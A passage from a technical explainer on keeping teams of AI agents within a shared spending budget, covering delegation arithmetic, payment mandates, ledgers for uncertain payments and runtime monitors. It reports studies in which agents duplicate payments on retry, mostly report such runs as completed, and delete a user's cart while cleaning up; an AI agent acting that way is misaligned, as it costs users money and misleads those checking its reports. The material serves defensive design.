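For three agents with a reliable connection, a common ledger is simpler. Exclusive shares are more useful when agents work at separate sites, when a common ledger would be too slow, or when one faulty agent must not use up everyone's money. The user can combine the two methods by giving each agent an exclusive $100 and leaving $200 in the common ledger. During an outage, each agent can then spend whatever remains of its $100, while larger purchases wait.

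## Delegating a budget and delegating a permission

So far the user has given money directly to A, B and C. An orchestrator can also divide its own budget among sub-agents, which may divide their parts again. Software often treats an agent's spending limit as another permission, like the sites it may visit or the tools it may use. That is risky because an orchestrator can copy a permission to its sub-agents without widening it, but if it copies its budget to each of them, together they can spend more than the user approved.

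### Copying a permission and splitting a budget

Suppose the user allows the orchestrator to buy up to $100 of office supplies. The orchestrator then allows sub-agent A to buy only paper and sub-agent B to buy only pens, each up to $100. Each sub-agent's permission is narrower than the orchestrator's, but if both spend their full $100, they will have obeyed their instructions and together spent twice what the user intended.

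"Up to $100" can be a permission or a budget. A permission describes which orders are acceptable, so any number of agents can hold it and use it repeatedly. A budget is used up as agents spend it, so each purchase leaves less for everyone.

The two also combine differently. *Bounded Agents* represents an agent's permissions as sets of allowed resources, actions and kinds of data, together with a set of forbidden combinations of actions. A sub-agent receives the intersection of the parent's allowed sets with those for its own role, and it inherits every prohibition. Intersecting a set P with itself changes nothing, whereas adding a budget b to itself doubles it:

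P ∩ P = P, but b + b = 2b.

Some numerical limits therefore behave like permissions. The orchestrator can give every sub-agent the same deadline of 5 p.m., maximum price per order or limit on how deeply it may delegate. It has to split money, tokens and the total number of orders among them. Time can be of either kind. If A and B work in parallel for an hour, they use two hours of computing time, but only one hour passes.

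### The conservation rule

Let Bᵥ be the budget of agent v and cᵥ the amount that v has spent itself. All amounts are non-negative. The conservation rule requires, for every agent v:

cᵥ + (sum of B_w over every child w of v) ≤ Bᵥ.

If every agent follows this rule, the whole team stays within the budget at the top. To prove it, let Tᵥ be the total spent by v and everyone below it. The claim is that Tᵥ ≤ Bᵥ for every agent, and the proof works upwards from the bottom of the tree:

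1. An agent with no children has Tᵥ = cᵥ, and the rule says that cᵥ ≤ Bᵥ.
2. For an agent with children, assume that each child w already satisfies T_w ≤ B_w. Then Tᵥ = cᵥ + (sum of T_w) ≤ cᵥ + (sum of B_w) ≤ Bᵥ.
3. Repeating the second step eventually reaches the orchestrator, so the whole team spends at most the orchestrator's budget.

For example, an orchestrator with $500 gives $200 to A, $150 to B and $120 to C, and keeps $30 for delivery. C gives $70 to a new agent, D, and keeps $50. The orchestrator doesn't need to track D, because C's branch can't cost more than $120. Each parent only has to check that the amounts it gives out and keeps add up to no more than its own budget.

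By the same argument, if D spends $80 when its budget is $70 and every other agent obeys the rule, the team exceeds $500 by at most $10.

A parent can also recover money that a child doesn't need. If A finishes after spending $170, the orchestrator replaces A's $200 with $170 in its own sum and has $30 more to use. This is safe only when A can no longer spend and has no unconfirmed orders.

### Testing the rule on a team of agents

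Ye and Tan apply the rule through contracts, which specify an agent's task, tools, resource limits, deadline and criteria for success. An orchestrator writes a subcontract for each sub-agent, and the limits in the subcontracts may not add up to more than the orchestrator's own. They suggest holding back 10% to 15% for coordination and unexpected costs. With $500 and a 10% reserve, A, B and C would get $150 each. If A finished after spending $120, its unspent $30 would increase the reserve from $50 to $80.

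Ye and Tan tested this on 50 research topics. A researcher agent, an analyst agent and a reporter agent worked one after another with a joint allowance of 100,000 tokens, and the researcher could make at most six web searches. They report zero violations of the conservation rule, meaning that the agents' allowances stayed within the joint total in all 50 trials.

In one of those trials, however, an agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software halted it. The zero therefore refers to how the orchestrator divided the budget, not to what the agents used. The software counted each model call's tokens only after the call had finished, so it could stop the next call but not the one that exceeded the allowance. The proof assumes that each agent stays within its allowance, and this one didn't. *Concordat* reduces the problem by limiting each response to the number of tokens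 left, although a long prompt can still use more than expected. The agents also worked in sequence, so the trials didn't test whether two of them could claim the same part of the budget at once.

In a separate test of runaway loops, a coding agent and a reviewer worked on 70 programming problems, with and without a contract. The contract cut average token use from 34,606 to 3,461. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The contract also halved the maximum number of rounds from six to three and told the agents how much of their budget was left, so the token limit doesn't explain the whole reduction. Average use with the contract was about 7% of the 50,000-token allowance, so most runs probably never came near it.

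### Checking the plan before any model call

An orchestrator that plans its delegation in advance can check the arithmetic before spending anything. Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, describe a coding system that does this for six resources. One of their examples has these budgets:

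| Agent | Iterations | Calls | Tokens | Seconds | Retries | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 30 | 100 | 500,000 | 300 | 5 | 3 |
| Researcher | 15 | 50 | 100,000 | 120 | 2 | 1 |
| Coder | 10 | 35 | 50,000 | 60 | 2 | 1 |
| Tester | 5 | 15 | 10,000 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of the three sub-agents | 30 | 100 | 160,000 | 210 | 5 | 2 |

The rule has to hold in every column. The software visits each agent and each delegation once, adds up the budgets and rejects the plan if any sum is too large. If the coder's budget were 36 calls, the sum would be 101 and the software would reject the plan, even with 340,000 tokens unassigned.

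The example also shows how easy it is to forget the parent's own usage. The three sub-agents together have all 30 iterations and all 100 calls, so the orchestrator can't use any itself. The shorter rule in the example's diagram requires only that the children's budgets fit within the parent's, so the orchestrator could use one iteration and bring the team's total to 31. The formal definition prevents this by including the parent's usage.

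A check before the run can't replace enforcement during it. The proof by Talluri and colleagues assumes that every tool call has a fixed cost and that a tracker stops each agent at its own limit. If costs vary and the planner knows only their averages, the guarantee applies only to the expected total, and any single run may exceed the budget. An orchestrator that adds a sub-agent partway through also has to repeat the check. Checking early is still useful because it rejects an impossible plan before any of the budget is spent.

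### Ceilings that fall along a chain

*Bounded Agents* instead gives each agent a ceiling no higher than its parent's, and by default 70% of it. A sub-agent also inherits the amount its parent has already used. The main quantity is the "blast radius", a score for the harm an agent could do. For example, a shared team document scores 0.40 and a production database 0.88. The paper proves that the set of resources an agent can still affect never grows from one level of delegation to the next.

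Suppose the orchestrator has a ceiling of 1 and has used none of it. A's ceiling is then 0.7, and A uses 0.40 of it to edit a shared document. If A delegates to D, D's ceiling is 0.49 and D inherits the 0.40 that A has used, which leaves 0.09. That is too little for D to edit another such document, so the limit works along this chain.

Now suppose the orchestrator delegates directly to A, B and C, and all three edit the same document. Each starts with a ceiling of 0.7 and inherits the orchestrator's usage, which is zero, so each edit is allowed. Together the edits use 1.20, which exceeds the orchestrator's ceiling. The theorem still holds, because it compares each agent only with the agents above it, and none of the three inherits what the other two have used.

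Giving each child a lower ceiling than its parent doesn't by itself limit the siblings' combined spending to the parent's budget. If each agent has n children and gives each one a fraction f of its own ceiling, the ceilings at depth d add up to (n × f)ᵈ times the top ceiling. With three children per agent and f = 0.7, the nine agents two levels down have ceilings totaling 4.41 times the original, or $2,205 from a $500 budget. To divide the budget safely, n × f must be at most 1, with room left for the parent's own costs.

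The alternative is shared accounting, in which the ledger charges each purchase to the agent that makes it and to every agent above it. Let Uᵤ be everything spent or reserved by agent u and its descendants. When an agent requests an action with maximum charge m, the ledger accepts only if, for that agent and every agent above it:

Uᵤ + m ≤ Bᵤ.

The ledger then adds m to all these totals in the same indivisible step. With a $500 budget and the default ceiling of 70%, A, B and C can each spend up to $350. If A has spent $300 and B requests $250, the request is within B's ceiling, but it would bring the orchestrator's total to $550, so the ledger rejects it.

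With shared accounting, the children's ceilings can safely add up to more than the parent's budget. No agent can take more than 70% of the money, and whatever one leaves is available to the others. But every purchase depends on the common ledger and is subject to its delays and outages. Budgets that follow the conservation rule let each branch work independently, but money may sit unused in one branch while another runs out.

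An implementation of *Bounded Agents* could keep a total across siblings. The design tracks budgets outside the model and updates them in one step before each action, and in one test it blocked a third transfer when the limit was two. But the proof doesn't require a total across siblings, and the 99 delegation scenarios in the evaluation are chains of two to eight steps.

### Making a budget impossible to copy

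Splitting a budget protects the total only if the parent stops using the original. Khan's Rust library enforces this by giving budgets an affine type, whose values a program can use at most once. The compiler rejects code that tries to reuse a budget after delegating it. Splitting a $500 budget into $200 and $300 uses up the original and produces two new ones. Spending uses up the old budget and returns a smaller one with a receipt, and merging uses up two budgets to produce one.

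Khan wrote nine small programs that broke these rules, for instance by copying a budget or using it after a split, and the compiler rejected all nine. Khan's library still allows a program to lose a budget. A related kind of type, called a linear type, would prevent this by requiring the program to use each value exactly once.

Splitting a budget can still block calls that the whole budget would cover. In Khan's race test, a shared counter with a lock let one of three calls through. When the agents instead had a third of the same cap, or 0.02 cents each, none could reserve the 0.031 cents its call needed. When Khan raised the cap to 0.1 cents, each share was about 0.033 cents and all three calls succeeded, at a total cost of 0.069 cents.

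The type guarantees only that the program doesn't use the same budget twice. At runtime, the program still has to compare each charge with the amount left. The library also lets only listed parts of the program create budgets, so that the program can't create new ones at will.

The guarantee also holds only within a single running program, or process. To send a budget to an agent on another machine, the program has to turn it into data, and data can be copied. A faulty sender could transmit the same $200 twice, and the receiver could create two budgets from it. A process that restarts from an old backup could recover money it had already spent. The compiler can't detect either fault, because neither involves using a value twice within one program. Preventing them requires a ledger that gives each transfer an identifier and accepts each transfer only once. Khan outlines a service for budgets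 shared between processes but hasn't built it.

Most of the projects in Khan's catalogue use Python, which has no affine types. Khan's Python version marks each budget as used and checks the mark at runtime, so it catches a mistake only when the faulty line runs.

### A negative allowance

An early version of *Concordat* accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $500 could give a child an allowance of −$100 and have $600 left. This is a hard case for both the conservation rule and affine types.

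A check on the sum of the allowances would have missed this. An affine type would have missed it too, because the parent uses its original budget only once. The proof of the conservation rule fails at the child, because the child has spent nothing and zero already exceeds its budget of −$100.

The corrected version requires every amount to be finite and non-negative. Requiring finite amounts excludes NaN, or "not a number", a special value Python uses for undefined results. Testing whether NaN is greater than another number always returns false, so software that refuses any allowance greater than $500 would accept NaN. *Concordat* also forbids a child from having an unlimited amount of any resource that is limited for its parent.

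The same update fixed a second fault. The software that ran the agents ignored a dollar budget that had reached zero, so sub-agents would have kept spending even if the orchestrator had divided its money correctly.

### Mandates and payment tokens

When agents buy things, a payment company can enforce the limit outside the agents' own software. The protection this gives depends on whether the limit applies to each purchase or to a running total, and on who keeps that total.

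In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a user can sign an open mandate, which states the conditions under which an agent may pay. The agent later signs a closed mandate for a particular purchase and presents both. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the credential provider, the company that supplies the card or other means of payment, to check the purchase against every condition before releasing the payment details. If a card network takes part, it must make the same check.

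AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines both kinds of limit. The "amount range" limits each payment. The "budget" is cumulative, so the requested amount plus all earlier approved amounts must not exceed the maximum. A user who sets only an amount range of up to $100 and allows 12 monthly payments has authorised as much as $1,200.

The budget also has no stated unit. The amount range is in cents, although one of the specification's examples gives a maximum of 100.50. If a user wrote a budget of 50000 in cents, meaning $500, a company that read it as dollars would allow $50,000.

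The credential provider and the network must evaluate the budget, which requires the running total, but the budget's definition doesn't specify which of them keeps that total. If a mandate allows two cards from different providers, each provider could approve $500 unless they share a total. Also, not every verifier enforces the budget yet. Farigate, a service that checks AP2 mandates, records the budget but lists enforcement as future work.

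*ActWithin* (2026), a paper on batches of agent payments, notes that AP2 counts approvals, which can differ from payments that succeed. If a shop cancels A's $200 order after approval, that $200 may still count against the budget, which can leave the money unusable but can't cause overspending.

Two simultaneous requests are more dangerous because they could create a race at the provider. Under AP2, an agent must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one, but a faulty agent might break this rule. According to *ActWithin*, AP2's guidance for developers therefore places ordinary software around the agent's signing key to prevent overlapping mandates. The credential provider could also prevent the race by checking and adding in one step.

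AP2's current specification does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. If the user gives agents A, B and C each a mandate with a $500 budget, the three mandates together allow $1,500. The user can instead sign mandates that add up to $500, or give one mandate to the orchestrator and have it make every payment.

Stripe, a payments company, uses shared payment tokens, which let a seller charge a customer's card without seeing its number. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* explains that an agent creates a token for one seller and sets its maximum to the total price of the transaction. The maximum is cumulative, so a seller with a $200 token could not collect $200 twice. Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* lists the amount the seller has collected so far and a status for tokens that have reached their limit. Stripe's software library also includes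 an optional interval after which the allowance resets.

| Limit | What it covers | Who keeps the total |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 amount range | One payment | No total needed |
| AP2 budget | All payments under one open mandate | Credential provider or network |
| Stripe token maximum | Everything one seller collects with one token | Stripe |

Tracking spending separately for each mandate or token leaves a gap when an agent can replace one with another. Dakota, a payments company, used to track spending this way. To change a limit, a customer had to cancel the mandate and create a new one, which gave the agent a fresh budget. Dakota now lets customers change the limit while keeping the record of past spending. If an agent has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit and the customer raises the limit to $20,000, the agent has $11,000 left, not $20,000.

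Dakota also separates the limit for each payee from the limit on an agent's total payments. It warns that software that reads only the payee limits could schedule payments that exceed the total limit. Dakota counts each scheduled payment against the budget for the period in which it falls due, much as a ledger counts reservations.

The office purchases need the same kind of overall limit. If A, B and C create Stripe tokens for $200, $180 and $190, each token is valid and Stripe enforces each maximum correctly, but together the three sellers can collect $570. The software that issues the tokens has to treat each maximum as a reservation against the $500. After it issues the tokens for the chairs and the monitor, only $120 is unreserved, so it must not create the $190 token for the printer.

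## Lost replies, retries and payments that complete late

A team of agents can overspend even when its orchestrator has divided the budget correctly. If a shop's reply gets lost, the payment may or may not have gone through, and software that wrongly treats it as failed can allocate the same money twice.

### Three payments from a budget for two

Zhu and Wang illustrate the problem with a budget for two paid actions. The orchestrator gives one to A and one to B, as the conservation rule allows. Then:

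1. B makes its payment.
2. A reserves its unit of the budget and sends a payment request, but no reply arrives.
3. After a timeout, the controller, which is the software that manages the budget, treats A's payment as failed and returns the unit to the orchestrator. B can now use it.
4. B makes another payment.
5. A's original payment goes through.

The agents have made three payments from a budget for two, although the shares never added up to more than two. The mistake was in step 3, where the controller released money for a payment that could still complete.

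### Why no timeout is long enough

A longer timeout makes this less likely but can't rule it out. Suppose the controller releases the money if it has received nothing after t minutes, where t can be any number. In one case, the network lost A's request and the shop will never charge for it. In another, the request is waiting in a queue and the shop will charge for it at minute t + 1. By minute t, the controller has received nothing in either case, so any rule it follows gives the same result in both. If it releases the money in the first case, it also releases it in the second, and B can spend it before A's charge arrives.

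Asking the shop whether it has the order doesn't solve the problem either. An empty search result can mean that the request failed, is still running, or has finished but isn't visible yet, as *RetryBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to timeouts, points out. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) turns this into a proof. Suppose an agent always completes a lost purchase within time T. It must then send a second request by T whenever the first is lost. If the first request is only delayed and takes effect after T, every check before then also finds no order, so the agent sends a second request and buys twice.

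The proof does not apply if the shop guarantees a maximum delay. If every request takes effect within 90 seconds or not at all, and the order list is at most 180 seconds out of date, the agent can wait 270 seconds and then rely on the list. Li notes that few services document such a maximum.

Li tested nine models in 25,930 runs with simulated services for billing, email and similar tasks. When an action succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the action took effect after a delay, the same models repeated it in 56% of runs. In 123 of the delayed cases, an agent waited at least a minute before retrying, and all 123 ended in a duplicate. Nearly all these agents had waited as long as the service's records were documented to take to update, but they counted from the error message instead of from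 when the request would take effect, which they didn't know.

A fixed waiting rule did better when the delay was short and known. With a delay of 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before checking raised the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 39% to 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, that share was only 84% even with an hour's wait, and the average run took 50 minutes.

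An unreliable way to check whether an action went through can be worse than none. Agents duplicated about 30% of the actions they could look up afterwards but only 13% of those they couldn't, because they usually asked a human operator when they had no way to check.

### Operation keys

An operation key is an identifier that stays the same across retries, so that the receiver carries out the action only once. Suppose A sends its chair order with the key "chairs-1" and gets no reply. A can keep resending the order with the same key until one request takes effect, without having to find out what happened to the first. At most one will take effect, even if the original arrives late.

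In most of Li's runs, only two of the services accepted keys. When every service accepted them, agents attached a key in 98% of the runs with faults, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the tests with delayed requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or had changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to it. Automatic retries without keys cut the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%, because the software repeated requests before the model could check them.

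Keys also expire. A draft internet standard lets each server decide how long to remember them but, as *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) points out, doesn't explain how a client should keep its retries within that period. If a shop forgets keys after 24 hours and an outage delays A's retry by 30 hours, the shop will treat the retry as a new order. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) therefore doesn't accept an expired key as a reason to retry.

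Some payment interfaces don't require a key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examined a checkout interface that requires one in its web version but not in its version for MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP request without a key was valid, and in the paper's formal model, sending it twice could repeat the payment.

Even a key that works perfectly protects only against repeats of one operation. A's order for chairs and B's order for a monitor have different keys, so the shops will accept both even if the budget covers only one. As Zhu and Wang put it, a key does not allocate authority. The ledger must still determine which operations may use the money and how to treat that money while an outcome is unknown.

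### Six states for every dollar

In Zhu and Wang's protocol, every unit of the budget is always in exactly one of six states. The office budget might look like this partway through the project:

| State | Meaning | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Available | An agent may spend it | $90 |
| In transit | C has sent it to A, which hasn't accepted it yet | $50 |
| Reserved | B has a saved order that the gateway can't have sent yet | $60 |
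| Uncertain | A's chair order may have gone through | $200 |
| Spent | A receipt confirms the charge | $80 |
| Written off | The outcome is unknown and the money will never be reused | $20 |
| Total | | $500 |

The six amounts must add up to $500 after every step. An order that gets no reply stays in the uncertain state, which Zhu and Wang call quarantined, and is counted at its maximum charge. In the three-payment example, A's unit would have stayed uncertain after the timeout, and the ledger would have refused B's second payment.

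A receipt settles the order. Suppose A has reserved $10 and three paid calls, and the receipt shows a charge of $7.30 and one call. The ledger marks those amounts as spent and releases the remaining $2.70 and two calls. If the same receipt arrives twice, the second copy changes nothing. If another receipt for the same order shows $8.20, the ledger rejects it as a conflict.

### Recording an order before sending it

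The ledger also has to survive a crash at any moment, so the order in which it writes to disk matters:

1. The ledger saves the reservation together with the exact request, marked as not ready to send.
2. In one indivisible step, it moves the money from reserved to uncertain, saves a signed permit and marks the request as ready.
3. The gateway checks the permit and carries out the request.
4. The ledger settles the order when it has reliable evidence of the outcome.

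After a crash between steps 1 and 2, the saved record proves that the gateway can't have acted, so the ledger can release the money. After a crash between steps 2 and 3, the gateway hasn't acted either, but the record no longer proves it, so the money stays marked as uncertain until the gateway can confirm whether it acted. This sometimes ties up money unnecessarily, but the reverse order would be worse. If the ledger marked the money as uncertain only after sending the request, a crash in between could make a real payment look unsent, and the ledger would release the money for it.

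### What counts as proof that nothing happened

The ledger may release the full amount of an order only if it has one of two proofs. The first is its own record that the request never became ready to send, together with a permanent block on sending it. The second is a signed statement from the gateway that it never accepted the request and can no longer accept it. A timeout, a crashed agent, an expired lease or an agent's own report is not enough.

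If neither a proof nor a receipt arrives, the money's status can stay uncertain indefinitely. An administrator can close the matter by writing the money off, but the money then stays unusable whatever later evidence shows. A compromised agent could tie up money by placing orders that never resolve, so Zhu and Wang recommend limiting how much any one agent can reserve.

An agent may also lose contact and return after the controller has replaced it, so each share carries a generation number. Suppose A disappears while preparing an order under generation 1. Before giving A's money to a successor, the controller makes the gateway reject any new request from generation 1, including A's order if A reconnects and sends it. Updating only the controller's database wouldn't stop A, which could still reach the gateway. The block doesn't cancel orders that the gateway accepted earlier, so the successor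 receives the remaining money only after every earlier order and transfer has been settled, cancelled or written off.

### Four conditions that have to hold together

The protocol relies on four conditions. Zhu and Wang show that none is redundant by dropping one at a time while keeping the other three. Suppose the budget covers just one purchase:

- Each unit belongs to one agent. Without this condition, A and B can both reserve the same unit under different keys, and each makes a purchase with a valid receipt.
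- Each reservation covers one purchase. Without it, the shop could carry out A's order twice while the ledger contains only one reservation.
- Each receipt states the full charge. If a purchase costs one unit but its receipt shows zero, the ledger balances even though the real cost is missing from it.
- The gateway blocks old requests before anyone reuses their money. Otherwise the controller could give A's unit to B, after which the gateway accepts A's old order and both purchases go through.

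Components that each work as designed can therefore fail in combination. For example, a shop may recognise repeated requests by one identifier while the ledger gives every retry a new one. The ledger then can't match the shop's single order to its own records.

### Merging two branches

An agent can also count the same money twice when two branches of a task merge. Suppose the orchestrator sets aside $100 for delivery and sends that figure to both A and B. Both then pass their results to D, and each reports that $100 is left. If D adds the two reports, it will get $200, although both refer to the same $100.

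To prevent this, Zhu and Wang treat each unit of the budget as if it had a serial number. The ledger allows the merge only if the two branches bring no unit in common, and it removes the units from their old owners in the same step that gives them to D. In the example, both branches bring the same units, so the ledger rejects the merge. Real software can store ranges, such as cents 40,001 to 50,000, instead of a number for every cent.

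Using another agent's results doesn't give an agent any of that agent's budget. D can read the work of ten agents, but if it needs money, they have to transfer it.

### What Zhu and Wang tested, and what they assumed

Zhu and Wang prove that under their rules the six amounts always add up to the budget, and that actual charges plus the maximum cost of unresolved orders never exceed it. They also used software to check every reachable state of small versions of the protocol. A version with two budget units and two agents had 16,592 states, and none broke the rules. When they allowed refunds after a timeout, the software found an unsafe sequence within four steps. A second model covering splitting and merging had 21 states and no violations. When they removed the checks on merging, that model produced eight spendable units from a budget of four.

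The crash tests ran the ledger and the gateway as separate programs with their own databases and forcibly stopped them nine times across ten test sequences, just before or just after critical writes to disk. An independent checker found no violation in any of the ten sequences, and it caught the fault in a version that allowed timeout refunds. The prototype doesn't transfer money between ledgers or merge branches, so only the proof and the small models support those parts. The code isn't public, so others can't repeat the tests.

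These results depend above all on agents being unable to bypass the gateway. The gateway must also enforce each maximum charge, recognise repeated keys and report outcomes truthfully. Many services can't do all of this. If a service provides receipts but can't prove that an order never happened, the limit can still hold, but it may never be clear whether some of the money was spent. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the ledger is internally consistent but doesn't prove what was actually spent. The proof covers each issued budget separately, so a user who mistakenly issues the same $500 twice has authorised $1,000.

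### A new token for the same decision

Single-use payment tokens do not always prevent a retry from paying twice. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user confirms one transfer of $500. The agent receives a token and the transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost. The agent asks again, the issuer creates a second token, and the agent transfers another $500. The agent has made two transfers on one confirmation without reusing a token.

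The CapLease system keeps a permanent record of each decision to permit an action. The record links a precisely defined action to the user's confirmation and the number of times the agent may carry it out. A repeated request returns the existing record instead of a new permission. Each permitted use is first issued, then prepared and finally committed. Preparing a use and creating its operation key happen in one indivisible step, so two agents can't both claim the same use. After a crash, the software continues with the prepared use and its original key.

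Xu and colleagues measured how often agents ask again by giving models from three families 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes, in 10,152 runs. The agents made another, equivalent request in 39.8% of runs. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. Every run included some uncertainty, so these figures don't measure how often agents repeat requests in ordinary use. A system with single-use tokens issued a new token for each of the 4,036 repeated requests, while CapLease issued none.

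CapLease also produced no duplicate actions in 12,000 tests that killed and restarted its processes, as long as the receiving service honoured operation keys. When the service ignored them, duplicates appeared. An ordinary server ledger with the same records and steps did just as well, so the protection comes from the lasting record rather than the form of the token. CapLease counts uses rather than dollars, so it can ensure that A buys the confirmed chairs only once, but enforcing a shared $500 limit across different purchases still requires a ledger of amounts.

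### Retries that no longer look like retries

Traditional software repeats a failed request exactly. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that after a timeout an agent may instead change the details, split the request or switch to another tool. If A's order for four chairs at $200 gets no reply, A might order two chairs twice, or buy a similar set for $210 from another shop. The second shop never received the first order, so it has no key to compare.

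Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied failures that arose naturally when agents wrote programs to operate simulated shopping, email and payment apps. A program might add an item to a cart, save an address and then crash, and the agent would rewrite it and run it again. In 30 of the 143 confirmed cases where a program failed partway and the outcome was clear, the recovery caused harm. Adjusted for sampling, the rate is 24.6% (95% interval about 16% to 34%). Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something. Nearly all the confirmed cases involved the shopping app, and one small model accounted for more than half of them, so the rate may differ for other apps and models.

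In a follow-up with 17 cases, that small model had to give each operation its own key. This did not detectably reduce harm, because the model gave the same operation a new key after rewriting its program. Trofimov and Novikov also cite an earlier experiment in which agents generated new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries. Li's agents reused their keys far more reliably, perhaps because most of the models were stronger and could repeat a call instead of rewriting a program. In either case, it is safer to have software outside the model assign the keys.

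That software then has to decide which requests are the same. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the time period. A reworded order therefore gets a new key, as does one that A sends in the next period or hands over to B. Conversely, two identical orders that the user wants may share a key and be mistaken for one. Trofimov and Novikov estimated that keys based on content alone would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But these keys would also have matched necessary actions in 30 cases, such as when an agent emptied a cart and had to put the same product back.

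Rules written for each tool can detect some reworded requests. Xu and colleagues tested CapLease on 324 pairs of requests that differed in form but had the same effect, and such rules cut the share of pairs it missed from 13.9% to 0.9%. But CapLease treats an order from a different shop as a new action that needs a new confirmation, which the user might give without knowing that the first order may still arrive.

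*Mnemosyne* (2026), a system for checking workflows written by AI, instead identifies the obligation each payment is meant to meet. In its example, an agent tries to pay a hotel deposit again under a new key, and the system rejects the payment because the deposit for that booking is already paid or on its way. The office's orchestrator could create one obligation called "chairs" and hold back any second order for it, even from another shop. This works only if the orchestrator labels purchases consistently. If A can file its second order under "seating", the check won't block it.

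The budget limit holds even if nothing recognises the second order as a repeat. If A's first order for $200 is still uncertain, the ledger keeps that $200 charged, so the second order needs another $210 of available money. Both orders may go through and leave the office with eight chairs, but the $410 total is still within the budget. An agent that replans can defeat the operation keys that prevent duplicate purchases, but keeping uncertain orders charged still prevents overspending.

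### Refunds

Li counts a breach of the limit even if the charge is later refunded, because "a refunded double charge was still charged". A benchmark that checked only the final balance would count such a run as a success.

A refund also depends on someone noticing the mistake. In 90% of Li's main runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a person reading the report would have had no reason to ask for a refund. Trofimov and Novikov found that in 49 of 51 harmful recoveries, the harm remained at the end of the run. Attempts to clean up can also cause new damage. In three of their cases, the agent emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the task began.

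A refund can also get lost, arrive late or happen twice, so it needs its own operation key. In Zhu and Wang's ledger, money marked as spent never becomes available again, so if a shop refunds $200 and the user wants the agents to have it, the user must issue it as new budget. The user should do so only once the money has arrived, because a promised refund is as uncertain as a payment without a reply.

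## Cumulative limits as rules about whole sequences of actions

The ledger approves or refuses each order according to what came before it. Computer scientists study rules of this kind in runtime verification. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes it as a lightweight technique that analyses a system as it runs instead of exploring a complete model of it in advance. A program called a monitor reads the trace, or sequence of actions, one action at a time and checks it against a formally written rule. This suits AI agents because nobody has a complete model of what a language model will do, but a gateway can record every order an agent sends.

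### Safety properties

A safety property is a rule for which every violation has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), gives the exact definition. Let Γ be the set of traces that obey the rule, and let σ[..i] be the first i actions of a trace σ. The rule is a safety property if, for every σ outside Γ, there is an i such that:

σ[..i] followed by τ is also outside Γ, for every continuation τ.

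"The running total never exceeds $500" is a safety property. If a trace breaks this rule, some purchase first takes the total above $500. Every continuation of the trace from that point also breaks the rule, because it includes the same purchases.

The rule "the agents eventually use the whole budget" is not a safety property, because no prefix ever proves a violation. If the agents have spent $300 and then buy nothing for a month, they can still satisfy the rule by spending $200 tomorrow, and the same holds after any finite wait.

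Small changes in wording can change whether a limit is a safety property. "The net total is at most $500 when the project ends" is not a safety property if the agents can return goods, because a refund can still bring a total of $550 back within the limit. A deadline can make a requirement a safety property. Once Friday has passed, nothing can repair a breach of "the agents use the whole budget by Friday". But a monitor can't enforce this requirement by refusing orders, because the deadline will pass anyway. Schneider proves that a monitor that works by halting a program can enforce only safety properties, and notes that it can't enforce all of them.

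Schneider also shows that when several monitors watch the same program, they enforce all their rules together. The user can therefore run one monitor for the $500 budget and another for a limit on each supplier. However, each monitor must see every action its rule covers, so three monitors that each watch only one agent can't enforce the shared budget.

### Stopping the run, refusing an order or adding one

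Schneider describes these monitors as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states and a list of the actions it permits in each state. If the program attempts any other action, the automaton halts the program before the action happens. For example, a rule against sending messages after reading a file needs two states, one for before the program reads a file and one for after.

A $500 budget counted in cents would need 50,001 states, one for each possible total. Schneider avoids drawing such automata by storing the state in variables. The budget then needs one variable and one instruction, where m is the maximum charge:

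if spent + m ≤ 500, then set spent to spent + m.

Suppose the agents have $100 left and C requests a printer for $120. The condition fails, so a security automaton halts the whole run. This protects the budget, but it also prevents A from buying a $30 lamp that the agents can afford.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes monitors that can also suppress or insert individual actions. An edit automaton could suppress C's order and let the run continue, so C could order a $95 printer instead. The gateway in the earlier examples works this way. If B holds a $30 reservation for an order it hasn't sent, the automaton could instead insert a cancellation, raising the free amount to $130, and then let C's order through. This would put C's printer ahead of B's purchase, so the user would have to set the priorities.

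Edit automata can also enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. Suppose the user wants either both a desk and a matching chair or neither. Buying the desk alone breaks the rule, but buying the chair afterwards repairs it. An edit automaton can hold back the desk order until the agent also orders the chair, and then send both. This works only if the agent can continue without confirmation of the desk order, and the ledger has to keep the desk's price reserved in the meantime.

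### Writing the limits in a temporal logic

A temporal logic is a formal language for rules about events over time. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, added sums, counts and averages to one such logic. Their first example is a rule against withdrawing more than $10,000 from a credit card account within 31 days. In slightly simplified notation, the office budget becomes:

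□ ∀s. [SUM a over k, a. ◆ pay(k, a)](s) → s ≤ 500

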